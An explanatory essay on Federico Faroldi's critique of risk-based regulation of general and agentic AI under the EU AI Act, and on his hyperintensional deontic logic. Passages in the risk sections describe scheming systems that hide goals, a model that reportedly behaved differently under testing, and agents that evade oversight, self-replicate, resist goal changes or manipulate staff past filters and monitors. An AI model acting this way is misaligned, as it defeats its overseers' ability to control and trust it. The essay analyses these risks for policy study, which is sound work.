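# Federico Faroldi on the risks of general AI and the logic of obligation

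## Who is Federico Faroldi, and which ideas does his work start from?

Federico L.G. Faroldi is a philosopher and logician who teaches ethics, law and artificial intelligence at the University of Pavia in Italy. He defends one main claim about how governments should regulate dangerous AI and another about how words like "ought" and "may" work in logic.

He argues that the usual way of making products safe fails for AI systems that are sufficiently general agents. A safety engineer asks what a product is for, lists the ways people might foreseeably misuse it, and estimates how likely and how bad the resulting harms are. A coffee machine, his example, allows so few misuses that an engineer can list them all, but nobody can do this for a system that combines actions in ways its developers never anticipated. In *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, a policy brief on European law,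 Faroldi (2026) adds that better data and more careful testing would not help, because the problem comes from the nature of general agents.

Standard logic allows logically equivalent sentences, those true in exactly the same possible circumstances, to be swapped for each other within a statement about duty. Faroldi thinks this is a mistake because the swap can turn a true statement about what someone ought to do into a false one. Logicians call such contexts hyperintensional. In the abstracts of his papers on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, he extends the claim from obligations to the reasons behind them.

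### From logic to AI regulation

Faroldi worked on logic before he turned to the risks of AI. According to his website, he received his doctorate in logic and philosophy in 2017 and held a research post at Ghent, in Belgium, the following academic year. He spent most of 2018/19 at New York University with Kit Fine, the philosopher best known in this area for truthmaker semantics. This theory of meaning assigns each sentence the specific states or acts that make it true, where older theories use whole possible worlds. Faroldi had already co-written a truthmaker account of permission and obligation in 2016, and he uses the method throughout his book *Hyperintensionality and Normativity* (2019). He went to Salzburg on a grant in 2019/20 and led a Swiss-funded project at Bern until 2024.

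Faroldi first published on AI in 2021, with an article on general AI and transparency in the European Union's AI Act, which was then a draft. He moved to Pavia in 2022. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, invited him to become an affiliate there. Faroldi criticises the European rules and has also worked on them. In 2024–25 he sat on the working group for the Code of Practice, which providers of large AI models can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act.

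In September 2025, the University of Pavia opened the Center for Reasoning, Normativity and AI (CERNAI) in its law department, with Faroldi as director. According to the launch announcement (CERNAI, 2025), the Italian research ministry is supporting the centre with more than 1.2 million euros for his project on "generic reasoning", which means drawing a general conclusion from a single significant case while tolerating exceptions. This logic grant currently funds the centre, which also publishes work on AI policy. In the announcement, the centre promises to build models of generic reasoning into AI systems. The goals on its project page are more modest: a formal model, its application to norms, scientific case studies and mathematics, and a contribution to hyperintensional logic.

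### What "risk" means

Faroldi takes his survey of the meanings of "risk" from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whose entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Risk* (2007), separates five technical senses. In the first three, the word can mean an unwanted event that may or may not occur, such as lung cancer; a cause of such an event, such as smoking; or the probability of such an event, as when a doctor puts a smoker's risk of an early death from smoking at about 50%.

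In the fourth sense, risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. If an accident has a one in a thousand chance of killing 200 people, the risk is 0.2 expected deaths. This usage entered risk analysis through an American study of reactor safety in 1975, and Hansson describes it as the standard technical meaning in many disciplines today. The fifth sense belongs to decision theory, where people decide "under risk" if they know the relevant probabilities and "under uncertainty" if they know them only partly or not at all.

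Hansson cautions that outside textbook examples with fair dice and coins, hardly anyone knows a probability for certain, so treating a decision as one under risk simplifies it. This does little harm for a machine part with a long, well-documented record of failures, but it is much less reliable for a new type of part, for which the only figures are experts' estimates.

In *A(G)I and Risk*, the slides for a talk, Faroldi (2024) quotes the product-safety definition of risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a document for people who draft safety standards. It defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. "Harm" covers injury or damage to people's health and damage to property or the environment. The probability depends on how exposed people are to a hazard, whether a hazardous event happens, and what anyone can do to avoid or limit the harm. The AI Act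 also defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm.

Faroldi presents this as a different notion from Hansson's five, though it is close to the fourth, which multiplies likelihood by severity. The Guide doesn't specify how to combine the two, so a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other would also satisfy its wording. With either method, an assessor has to identify the harm and give a usable estimate of how likely it is and how bad it would be.

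Faroldi defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, with extinction as the standard case. This formulation goes back to the philosopher Toby Ord. It is closer to Hansson's first sense of risk than to the Guide's, because it identifies a terrible event without attaching a number to it.

### General, generative and agential systems

The slides define general AI, or AGI, as a highly autonomous system that is not specialised for particular tasks and can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human, at least as well as the average human. Differences that come from having a biological body are excluded. The opposite is narrow AI. Generality in this sense comes in degrees and falls short of superintelligence. It is also independent of the old dispute between "weak" and "strong" AI, which is about whether a machine merely behaves intelligently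 or really has a mind.

General AI is easy to confuse with generative AI, and Faroldi thinks European regulation fails to distinguish them. Generative AI learns the patterns in its training data and produces text, images or other data in response to prompts. "General" refers instead to breadth and autonomy, so a program that only draws pictures is generative but quite narrow. The EU AI Act uses a third term, "general-purpose AI model", for a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, whether or not it is autonomous, and that other companies can build into their own products.

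Faroldi's third category cuts across these. He calls a system agential if it may find new means to a given end, pursue unexpected intermediate goals, and even pursue a new final goal. Suppose a company asks an AI assistant to reduce its travel costs. The assistant might find a way to combine fares that no employee had thought of, which is a new means. It might first try to get access to the directors' calendars, which is a new intermediate goal. In the extreme case, it would pursue a final goal other than lower costs.

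The slides list these clauses but don't specify whether a system must meet all of them or just one. If one is enough, a chess program that finds an unknown winning line already counts as agential, and the category is very broad. Requiring all of them would limit it to systems that could adopt ultimate goals of their own. The repeated "may" also makes the definition depend on what a system could do, which is harder to check than what it has done. Faroldi applies his conclusion to "truly agential systems", general or not, and "truly" suggests that a system must meet all the clauses.

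By 2026 he had changed his vocabulary somewhat. The policy brief is about "agentic" systems, which act in the world as well as producing outputs. Examples include assistants that book flights and manage schedules, coding agents that write and deploy software, and research agents that search and compile reports. The later version of the claim is much easier to test because these products are on the market, while the 2024 talk was largely about a machine that did not yet exist.

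He is more cautious about what goes on inside such systems. Fondazione Bassetti's *Intenzione e responsabilità negli agenti di intelligenza artificiale* summarises a talk in which he started from a minimal notion of agency, taken from the psychologist Michael Tomasello, that an agent uses feedback to control its own actions. On intention, he recommended an instrumentalist approach, which means looking for the components of intention that could apply to non-biological systems. The law already uses two such components, a belief about what one's conduct will bring about and a will to bring it about, and courts infer both from behaviour and context. He said that even if some AI agents have intentions, that would not be enough to make them responsible, because many simple animals behave intentionally and nobody holds them responsible.

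### How the EU AI Act sorts systems

The Act has been in force since August 2024 and sorts AI partly by use and partly by type of model. A system is high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants. Its provider must run a risk-management system, govern the data, keep documentation and automatic records, inform users, allow for human oversight, and ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. To identify risks, the provider starts from the system's intended purpose, the use it is designed for, and also considers reasonably foreseeable misuse. General-purpose models, the large models behind today's chatbots, fall under separate rules that do not require an intended purpose. Most providers of these models have only transparency duties, which are to keep technical documentation, share information about the model and cooperate with the European Commission. Some models count as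 posing "systemic risk", meaning roughly that their high-impact capabilities could cause serious harm at scale across the Union. One sign of this is how much computing power was used to train them. Their providers must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, mitigate the risks they find, report incidents and secure the model against attack. The categories can overlap, because a company may build a high-risk application on top of a general-purpose model.

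These duties take effect at different times. Those for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, as Eunews reported the day before in *Generative artificial intelligence*. The high-risk rules were due a year later, but in the meantime Parliament and Council agreed to delay much of the Act, according to GRIP's *You talkin’ to me?*. A commentary on AIhub predicts meaningful enforcement only in 2027–2028. The rules Faroldi criticises most directly, those based on intended purpose, have therefore hardly been tested in practice.

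### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Georg Henrik von Wright and others developed it from the 1950s onwards. According to *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents*, it is potentially useful for reasoning about how a system ought to behave as well as how it does behave. The standard version adds one new symbol, O, and the formula OA means "it ought to be that A". An act is forbidden if its negation is obligatory (O¬A), and permitted if it is not forbidden (¬O¬A).

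Possible worlds supply the meaning. A possible world is a complete way things might be, and from the standpoint of any given world some worlds are ideal, in that everything which ought to happen does happen there. OA is then true at a world exactly when A is true in *all* the worlds that are ideal from its standpoint. If Anna ought to pay her rent, she pays it in every ideal world. The system rests on two axioms and a rule:

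- O(A → B) → (OA → OB): if it ought to be that A implies B, and it ought to be that A, then it ought to be that B.
- OA → ¬O¬A: nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- If A is a theorem of logic, so is OA.

Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, describe this system as the modal logic K with a seriality axiom. Seriality, the second axiom above, requires every world to have at least one ideal world. Conflicting promises are a problem for this requirement. Suppose Anna has promised one friend to attend a party and another friend to stay away. She can't do both in any possible world, so no world is ideal. If the logician drops seriality to allow for her case, every sentence is true in all of the ideal worlds, because there are none, and so everything becomes obligatory. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) lists this result, known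 as deontic explosion, among the standard system's many puzzles.

Faroldi objects to a feature of standard deontic logic that causes problems even when duties don't conflict. If A and B are logically equivalent, they are true in the same worlds, and therefore in the same *ideal* worlds, so OA is true exactly when OB is. For example, "Anna pays the rent" is equivalent to "Anna pays the rent, or she pays the rent and breaks a window", because both are true whenever she pays and false whenever she doesn't. So the logic implies that she ought to do the one if and only if she ought to do the other. Yet a tenant given the second sentence as an instruction could fairly conclude that breaking a window was an acceptable way to comply. Faroldi argues that theories of this type are too coarse-grained because they distinguish sentences only by the worlds in which they are true.

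Both halves of Faroldi's work also use the concept of a normative reason, a consideration that counts for or against doing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes it from a motivating reason, the consideration on which a person actually acts. A gas leak is a normative reason to leave the house even for someone who hasn't smelled it. Philosophers often explain obligation by saying that one ought to do whatever the reasons, weighed together, favour. In 2019 Faroldi argued on purely formal grounds that normative reasons cannot be consistently weighted and added up, but a 2023 paper starts from the premise that people can aggregate reasons to decide what they ought to do. In the policy brief he applies the concept to machines, calling an agent reason-responsive if it can change its behaviour in response to normative reasons and not merely to causal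 incentives.

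## Why does he say that the usual notion of risk fails for general AI?

Faroldi published his case in July 2024 as "Risk and artificial general intelligence", an article in the journal *AI & Society*. His slides from that April cover the same ground step by step. He doesn't number his premises there, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. To manage a risk in the product-safety sense, someone has to identify a possible harm and estimate its probability and severity, starting from the product's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse.
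2. For the worst harms that general AI might cause, nobody has a trustworthy probability or a suitable scale of severity.
3. A system that can find its own means and goals has no fixed purpose from which an assessor could pick out particular risks.
4. So nobody can carry out the product-safety procedure for such a system.

The conclusion could hold without the second premise. Faroldi writes that even if people could establish the probabilities and severities and agree on how to combine them, the autonomy of real agents would still seem to rule out isolating particular risks.

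### Putting a number on extinction

The usual notion of risk works well when harms are frequent and have a price. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, uses the example of a medical chatbot that gives wrong advice 1% of the time. If the average liability claim is $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. A hospital could check both figures against its records.

Nobody has such records for human extinction. Faroldi points out that it is hard to set a probability for very unlikely events, and harder still for unknown ones. He also objects to the usual way of measuring the loss. His example is the American judge Richard Posner, who gives extinction a disutility that is an ordinary real number. However large that number is, a low enough probability makes the expected loss negligible.

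Some invented figures illustrate this. Suppose extinction counts as a loss of 10¹⁰, somewhat more than one unit for each person alive, and has a one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) chance of happening. The expected loss is 10¹⁰ × 10⁻¹² = 0.01. One certain death, a loss of 1, is a hundred times worse by this measure, so a regulator who could prevent only one of the two should prevent the single death. Assigning a larger loss to extinction only lowers the probability at which this happens, since for a loss of L, any probability below 1/L gives an expected loss below 1.

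If harms are measured in real numbers, a long enough series of smaller disasters is also as bad as extinction. On the same scale, ten thousand disasters that each kill a million people are exactly as bad as extinction. Faroldi wants to preserve a break between catastrophic and existential risk. If someone thinks extinction is different in kind because it also ends everything humanity might have become, they can't express this by assigning it a larger real number.

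The cancellation depends on that one-in-a-trillion figure. At one in a hundred, the expected loss is a hundred million deaths, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis would support very expensive precautions. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on reducing catastrophic risk. The real-valued scale is therefore a smaller problem than the missing probability. An analyst who can't say whether the probability is 10⁻² or 10⁻¹² gets expected losses that differ by a factor of ten billion.

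### Making the loss infinite

One response is to treat extinction as an infinite loss. For any ordinary positive probability p, p × ∞ = ∞, so even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction outweighs every finite loss, including the certain death of a billion people. But this also makes differences in the probability of extinction irrelevant. A 50% chance and a one-in-a-trillion chance both have an infinite expected loss, so a regulator comparing expected losses has no reason to prefer the second.

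In *Surreal Decisions* (2020), Chen and Rubio show the same fault with three coin flips. Each gives infinite utility on heads. On tails, the first gives a utility of 10,000, the second 0 and the third −10,000. They think a rational person would rank the flips in that order, but the expected utility of each is ∞. They solve this by replacing ∞ with ω, an infinite number from the mathematician John Conway's system of surreal numbers, which keeps the familiar rules of arithmetic. The flips are then worth 0.5ω + 5,000, 0.5ω and 0.5ω − 5,000, which restores the ranking. Likewise, a 50% chance of extinction is now much worse than a one-in-a-trillion chance. The system also contains infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than any positive real number. If the probability of extinction were 1/ω, the expected loss would be (1/ω) × ω = 1, which is finite.

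Infinite values conflict with the continuity axiom of standard decision theory. Lehmann, in *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making*, describes a patient who can do nothing and die within weeks, or have an operation that leads either to a long, happy life or to immediate death. Continuity implies that at some low chance of success the patient would be indifferent between having the operation and doing nothing. Lehmann holds that a patient can rationally choose the operation at *any* positive chance of success, and he represents this preference by giving the long life infinite utility. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses a related system, the hyperreal numbers, to give precise infinite values to gambles, and this method also violates continuity.

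Faroldi seems to be exploring this route with Luca Zanetti, a philosopher at the IUSS school in Pavia. The slides cite a joint manuscript, "On How Much It Matters: The Mathematics of Existential Risk", where they call catastrophic and existential risks impossible to quantify on familiar scales. The two were due to present it in October 2024, according to the workshop programme, IUSS Pavia's *Risk, Harm and Freedom* (2024). Zanetti's CV also lists a joint talk, later cancelled, on existential risk "with Non-Standard Measures". In a profile, Future of Life Institute's *Federico Faroldi*, Faroldi says he wants to define existential risk so that risk-management guidelines like ISO 31000 can take it into account. So when he calls severity impossible to estimate, he means that it can't be estimated with the scales now in use.

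Extinction would still dominate every other concern if its loss were represented by an infinite number, ω. A safety measure that lowers the probability of extinction from 0.002 to 0.001 reduces the expected loss by 0.001ω, which exceeds any finite loss the measure could cause. The same would be true of a measure that lowered the probability by one in a trillion and impoverished everyone alive. Shulman and Thornley similarly object that a prominent longtermist argument would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, and they conclude that democratic governments can't use it to guide policy.

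### The Act's procedure

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to follow a fixed series of steps. Because the Act was delayed, these duties remain largely untested in late 2026. Faroldi asks whether each step could work for AGI.

The provider first identifies known and foreseeable risks. Faroldi calls this impossible because nobody knows exactly what AGI will look like or be able to do. That is too strong for broad kinds of risk. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) draws 13 categories of risk and 50 contributing sources from 86 papers, covering threats from environmental harm to loss of control. An earlier review of 16 articles, summarised in AI Risk Repository's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), found six categories for AGI alone. But "loss of control" only names a type of outcome. To prevent it, a provider needs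 to know how a particular system might cause it, and Faroldi's doubt about that is more plausible.

He next considers estimation, which he thinks is difficult for probability and impossible for severity. Part of the difficulty is moral. Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that analysts worry at least as much about similarly bad outcomes as about extinction itself, so an assessor first has to decide which outcomes count. *Democratising Risk* objects that any definition in terms of lost value ties the field to one group's values. This objection also applies to Faroldi's own definition, which refers to humanity's long-term potential.

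Faroldi argues that only evaluation, the decision whether a risk is acceptable, still works for general AI. He says existential risks should never be acceptable, and we can apply that rule without estimating their size.

The provider must then design the system to eliminate or reduce the risks as far as possible. For AGI this means alignment, or getting the system to pursue the goals people want it to. Faroldi says that no theory guarantees alignment even for narrow AI. He cites "goal misgeneralization", where a system learns a different goal from the one its developers meant to teach it, and "scheming", where it hides such a goal.

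Providers must control whatever risks remain. This seems hardly possible to Faroldi, since a misaligned AGI may take control. But his definition of AGI requires only the abilities of an average human, and an average human can't usually defeat a well-guarded institution. So his objection holds only if the system is unusually capable or many copies of it work together.

Providers also have to inform and train users, but they can't warn anyone about dangers they can't anticipate. Faroldi says testing is out of the question because nobody may deploy an AGI before safely eliminating the risks. This conflates testing with deployment, since a developer can first test a system in a closed environment. He has better objections elsewhere in the slides, where he says that evaluations rely mostly on benchmarks rather than real-life use, that there was early evidence in 2024 that the model Claude 3 Opus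 changed its behaviour when tested, and that even adversarial tests can hardly simulate harms that build up from many interactions over a long time.

### Agents already in use

In the 2026 policy brief, Faroldi extends the argument to the assistants and coding agents already on the market.

He argues that these agents have no stable purpose. A provider could say that an assistant is for "helping users", but this is too broad to identify any risks, and a narrower purpose would misdescribe a product that is valuable because it does whatever its user needs. He takes the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which don't require an intended purpose, as a tacit admission of this. The law may be more flexible than he suggests. ANITI's *Agentic AI a legal perspective* (2026), a presentation from a French AI institute, bases the intended purpose on the documentation, the instructions and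 the workflow design. If a company gives a general agent access only to its invoices and instructs it to check them, the agent has a fairly specific purpose, whatever else the underlying model can do, but the problem remains for all-purpose personal assistants.

The possible misuses are also open-ended. Faroldi says that a coding agent's possible behaviours approach whatever is computable. But the same is true of an ordinary laptop, and the Act covers only *reasonably foreseeable* misuse, not every possible misuse. The real difference from a laptop is that an agent may discover a harmful sequence of actions without anyone thinking of it first.

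Finally, an agent can change the probabilities that an assessor is trying to estimate. Suppose a payment agent made one wrong transfer in a thousand last year, then learned that small payments clear faster and started splitting large ones. Some of the large payments now avoid a manual check, so last year's error rate no longer describes the agent. The agent can also change how severe a harm is, because its emails, edits and transactions alter the setting in which the harm occurs.

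Risk analysts have experience with adaptive opponents. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards, 2025) discusses cyberattacks, which are generally intentional and can hit many institutions at once. European financial regulators still treat them as a risk to manage. This suggests that an assessor of AI agents would have to revise estimates often and rely less on past frequencies, but it doesn't show that assessment is impossible.

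### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

Faroldi thinks the rules for general-purpose models inherit most of the problem, even though they don't require an intended purpose. The term "systemic risk" comes from financial regulation, where it refers to failures that cascade from one institution to the next. The Act still defines it in terms of "reasonably foreseeable negative effects", so a provider has to list the harms in advance. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* similarly argues that this wording doesn't account for how unpredictably risks cascade through connected systems. Faroldi adds that the Act puts the regulatory burden before deployment. This criticism is only partly fair, because providers of models with systemic risk must also report incidents.

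He credits the Code of Practice with identifying the danger. It lists, among the sources of systemic risk, the capabilities to act autonomously, evade human oversight, self-replicate and plan over long periods. It also lists tendencies to deceive, to resist changes to goals and to act without reasonable regard for legal duties, which it calls "lawlessness". But its remedies are to clean the training data, monitor inputs and outputs, train the model to refuse certain requests, release access in stages and offer tools to downstream companies. In his view these may work for a system that answers a prompt and stops, but an agent can do harm through a series of actions that are each innocuous. To manipulate an employee, for example, it might send ten friendly and accurate messages, none containing anything a filter should block. If people lose control of an agent because it gets around its filters,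 more filtering won't help.

The criticism is convincing for filters that look at one message at a time. A monitor that reads the whole record of an agent's actions could notice the pattern in the ten messages. But it would still have to recognise a plan that nobody had described to it, and an agent able to evade human oversight might evade the monitor too.

Hacker and colleagues instead criticize the Act for tying systemic risk to the capabilities of the "most advanced" models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities when its training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A smaller system deep inside critical infrastructure may therefore escape the rules, while a huge model with few connections to society falls under them. Research on finance has concentrated on interactions, and Hacker and colleagues want the law to cover them too, including cases where several models fail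 together or where a model and a platform amplify each other's errors. This would widen the category of systemic risk, but Faroldi's objection would remain, because the provider would have even more harms to foresee.

### Managing risk without probabilities

People manage many dangers without knowing how likely they are. In *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) agree with much of Faroldi's diagnosis. They say that general-purpose AI creates "severe uncertainty", in which people may foresee an outcome but can't give it a meaningful probability. For instance, anyone can predict that some users will trick a model into writing malware, but it isn't clear how to estimate the probability of this before large-scale release.

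For milder cases, they list methods that don't need a single exact figure, such as probability intervals. Suppose experts can say only that the chance of a serious accident lies between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred. If a safeguard is worth its cost even at one in ten thousand, the regulator can require it without settling the disagreement.

They also borrow a method from disaster planning that divides risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Nobody can prevent an earthquake, but a city can keep people out of the danger zone and strengthen its buildings. A regulator could limit how many people use a new agent, or make power grids harder to attack. Zanotti and colleagues admit that exposure and vulnerability are hard to estimate for systems with so many uses. The comparison with earthquakes also has limits that favour Faroldi. A general AI could look for weaknesses in the defences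 against it, and if the danger is extinction, everyone is exposed.

An assessor can also use scenarios, describing how a harm might unfold and looking for points at which to interrupt it, without saying how likely the whole sequence is. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) discusses this kind of modelling. Faroldi's own centre has published something comparable, Fina's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Risk Management Framework*, which repeats the three objections about purpose, misuse and probability. It then proposes a procedure for scoring an agent's risks by their effect on its autonomy, real-world impact, goal-directedness and generality. In the worked example, users become emotionally attached to an agent that simulates a person. The risk is rated high at first, then medium after the developer discloses what the agent is and limits how deep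 the relationship can become.

These scores are judgements, and they cover only risks that someone has already thought of. But the Act requires only reasonable foresight from providers, so scenario work that continues after release could largely meet its requirements for today's agents. Such work couldn't show that an agent has no other way to cause disaster, which a regulator would need to know before applying the rule that existential risks are never acceptable.

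### Is an existential risk ever acceptable?

Taken literally, that rule forbids any system with a nonzero probability of causing extinction. Since nobody can prove that the probability is zero, the rule would forbid general AI, and perhaps some biological research too. Faroldi comes close to accepting this. He says that if assessors can't isolate particular risks, the only mitigation left is a "maxmin" strategy, such as an extreme precautionary principle. A maxmin strategy picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

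Lehmann treats a version of this rule as a special case of expected utility with values that differ by infinite factors. If one outcome is infinitely worse than all the others, any option that can't lead to it is better than any option that might, and probabilities matter only in comparisons between options with the same worst outcome. Plain maxmin ignores probabilities even in those comparisons. Suppose a pandemic might kill everyone whether or not humanity builds general AI. The worst outcome is then the same either way, so plain maxmin favors neither choice.

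Surreal arithmetic lets us rank options even when losses are infinite, and a ban doesn't always rank highest. If a system added 0.001 to the probability of extinction but prevented pandemics that would have added 0.002, building it would reduce the expected loss by 0.001ω. So even someone who regards extinction as infinitely bad has no reason to reject every existential risk.

A threshold would be less drastic. *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, by the International Center for Future Generations, presents thresholds as a way to avoid systems with excessive risks while society still benefits from safe ones. This would suit the Act, whose controls reflect proportionality as well as precaution, as Teichmann explains in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*. But a numerical threshold requires a risk estimate to compare with it, and Faroldi says this estimate is missing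 for general AI. A regulator could instead base the threshold on capabilities, for example by forbidding the release of any model that can copy itself to other computers. Testers can check this without knowing the probability of extinction, although they depend on the model showing what it can do.

### Generality or power

Faroldi's argument starts from generality and autonomy, which may not be what makes a system dangerous. *Defining dangerous AI* (2025) argues that the usual concept of AGI picks out the wrong systems because it leaves out how agents affect one another. The paper offers a formal measure of "power-intelligence", an agent's capacity to exert influence across a range of similar environments it shares with other agents. A system counts as dangerous if it scores highly and its relations with the other agents, such as competition or dependence, might give it an incentive to harm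 them.

An AI system can be general without being powerful, or the reverse. A general assistant that runs on an isolated computer may have more possible behaviours than anyone can list, yet little chance to hurt anybody. A specialised program that controls a national power grid has a clear purpose but could do enormous damage. Generality explains why an assessor can't list the risks in advance, while power has more to do with how bad the harm could be. Faroldi's claim about existential risk needs both, but his definition of AGI includes only generality.

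## Why does he hold that equivalent duties can differ?

In 1941 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross noticed an odd consequence of treating commands logically. If someone ought to post a letter, it seems to follow that they ought to post it or burn it. Standard deontic logic gives this result in four lines. Let p stand for "you post the letter" and q for "you burn it":

1. Op: you ought to post the letter.
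2. p is logically equivalent to p ∧ (p ∨ q), because whenever you post the letter it is also true that you post it or burn it.
3. O(p ∧ (p ∨ q)), by swapping the equivalent sentence into line 1.
4. O(p ∨ q), because if you ought to do both of two things, you ought to do each of them.

Some logicians accept the conclusion. They say that "post it or burn it" does follow from "post it", because it is a weaker demand, but that people who hear it wrongly assume they have a choice. Svoboda, in *Are Deontic Modals Hyperintensional?*, recalls asking a conference audience, mostly philosophers, whether "feed the sheep" entails "feed the sheep or the goats". Most thought it didn't and some hesitated, but the logician Marie Duží vigorously defended the inference.

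A similar problem affects permission. A host who says "you may have coffee or tea" normally means the guest may have either. In standard deontic logic the sentence is true even if only one of the drinks is permissible, so a logician might want to add a free choice rule that lets us infer both PA and PB from P(A ∨ B). Now let p be "the guest has coffee" and q be "the guest steals the spoon". Since the guest either steals the spoon or doesn't, p is equivalent to (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ ¬q). If we substitute this for p in Pp and apply the new rule, we can infer P(p ∧ q), which means that a guest who may have coffee may have coffee and steal the spoon.

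Both derivations first replace a sentence with an equivalent one and then take a compound sentence apart. A logician can stop Ross's argument at either step. Sven Ove Hansson, whose survey of risk Faroldi also uses, rejects the general principle that whatever a duty entails is also a duty, but he thinks that giving up the replacement of equivalents would probably mean losing too much. Faroldi does give it up. In a grant summary for the Austrian science fund FWF, he says he wants logics "fine-grained enough to be useful to real-world agents".

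### His two arguments

Faroldi's first argument is deductive and has the same form as the example of the rent and the broken window. If logically equivalent sentences could always replace each other after "ought", then "you ought to drive" and "you ought to drive, or to drive and drink" would express the same obligation. He says they don't, because drink-driving would be an acceptable way to fulfil the second.

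Svoboda considers this just another version of Ross's paradox, caused by the way "or" works in instructions. Without "or", he thinks, swapping equivalent sentences does no harm. For example, "You ought to drive and drive and drive" sounds strange but adds no new obligation. Faroldi anticipates this objection in the notes to *Deontic Modals are Hyperintensional*, a chapter of Faroldi's 2019 book. He replies that his point covers all equivalent sentences, with or without "or", and that only their logical equivalence matters, even if speakers would hardly treat them as equivalent. This only partly answers the objection, because his premise that the two obligations differ itself relies on how people understand the sentences.

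An example without "or" would be a better reply. "You ought not to leave the letter both unposted and unburnt" is logically equivalent to Ross's conclusion, and it still suggests that burning the letter would be enough. So the word "or" can't be the whole explanation, though a defender of the standard logic could say the suggestion is misleading rather than false.

Another of Faroldi's examples is weaker. He contrasts "it ought to be the case that the pope shakes hands with Shakira" with "it ought to be the case that Shakira shakes hands with the pope", and says that the pope might have this obligation without Shakira having it. Svoboda answers that neither sentence says whose obligation it is. Faroldi seems to concede this in a note in the book chapter, where he treats the two sentences as entailing each other and says that only "the pope ought to" and "Shakira ought to" differ. A logician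 can handle that difference by labelling each obligation with the person who has it, and can still use possible worlds for the rest of the analysis.

The second argument is abductive, meaning that it infers a theory from how well the theory explains things. Faroldi says that a hyperintensional logic is simpler than its rivals and avoids several paradoxes at once, including deontic explosion. Anna's two promises about the party combine into O(A ∧ ¬A). In standard logic, A ∧ ¬A is equivalent to A ∧ ¬A ∧ B for any B, since neither can be true. We can therefore replace the first with the second inside the obligation and then separate out OB. If B is "Anna robs a bank", her promises oblige her to rob one. A hyperintensional logic doesn't allow this replacement, so Faroldi can accept that Anna's duties conflict without accepting that she must rob a bank.

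He also lists the Good Samaritan paradox, in which "it ought to be that a man has been robbed and Anna helps him" implies "it ought to be that he has been robbed". This derivation infers that each part ought to be from the claim that both ought to be, without swapping equivalents, so Faroldi has to restrict that step too, or formalise the example differently. Hyperintensionality alone therefore explains less than his list suggests.

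### Which acts make a sentence true

If logical equivalence is too coarse a test of whether two sentences express the same duty, a theory needs a finer one. Truthmaker semantics compares the things that make the sentences true. An exact truthmaker contains nothing irrelevant to the sentence's truth. In Faroldi's example, the fact that Italy is boot-shaped exactly verifies "Italy is boot-shaped", but the fact that Italy is boot-shaped and generally sunny doesn't.

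Anglberger, Faroldi and Korbmacher (2016), in *An Exact Truthmaker Semantics for Permission and Obligation*, apply this to acts. They associate with each act a sphere of acts it makes permissible and a sphere of acts it makes required. Leaving that relativity aside, their rules are:

- PA is true if *every* exact truthmaker of A is permissible.
- OA is true if *some* exact truthmaker of A is required.

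This solves the problem of the spoon. The exact truthmakers of "the guest has coffee" are acts of drinking coffee, and all of them may be permissible. The truthmakers of the longer sentence, "the guest has coffee and steals the spoon, or has coffee and doesn't steal it", are combined acts, one of which includes a theft. So the first permission can be true while the second is false. Free choice still holds, because every act that makes "coffee" true also makes "coffee or tea" true.

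The rule for obligation works less well. If posting the letter is a required act, that act makes both "you post the letter" and "you post the letter or burn it" true, so Ross's conclusion that you ought to post the letter or burn it still follows. The semantics makes that conclusion harmless, though, because a *permission* to post or burn the letter would require burning to be permissible too.

Svoboda objects to a closely related axiom in the logic that Faroldi published in 2019, which treats O(A ∨ B) as equivalent in meaning to OA ∨ OB. He says that the axiom, read from right to left, brings back Ross's paradox. Faroldi has a reply, because "A, therefore A or B" is not a theorem in his logic. Nobody can therefore get from "Jim ought to post the letter" to "Jim ought to post it or Jim ought to burn it", the step needed before the axiom could be applied. The reply is consistent, but it requires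 giving up one of the most basic inferences in classical logic.

The other direction is a more serious problem. If Jim ought to buy oranges or tangerines, the axiom implies that he ought to buy oranges or he ought to buy tangerines. But Jim may be free to choose, in which case he has no duty to buy either fruit in particular. Svoboda concludes that the logic can't describe a very common kind of obligation, and he seems to be right. The 2016 rule has the same defect because it ties an obligation to a single required act. A truthmaker theorist could instead say that a *set* of acts is required and that Jim complies by performing any of them, but would then have to abandon the axiom.

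### Does the logic prove too little?

Svoboda fears that hyperintensional logics tend to approve too few inferences. A logic that approved none would never lead anyone into error, but it would be useless. Suppose nobody is allowed to draw a square on the blackboard, but Tom may draw a regular quadrilateral on it. These statements contradict each other, but a logic that forbids replacing "square" with "regular quadrilateral" apparently can't show that they do.

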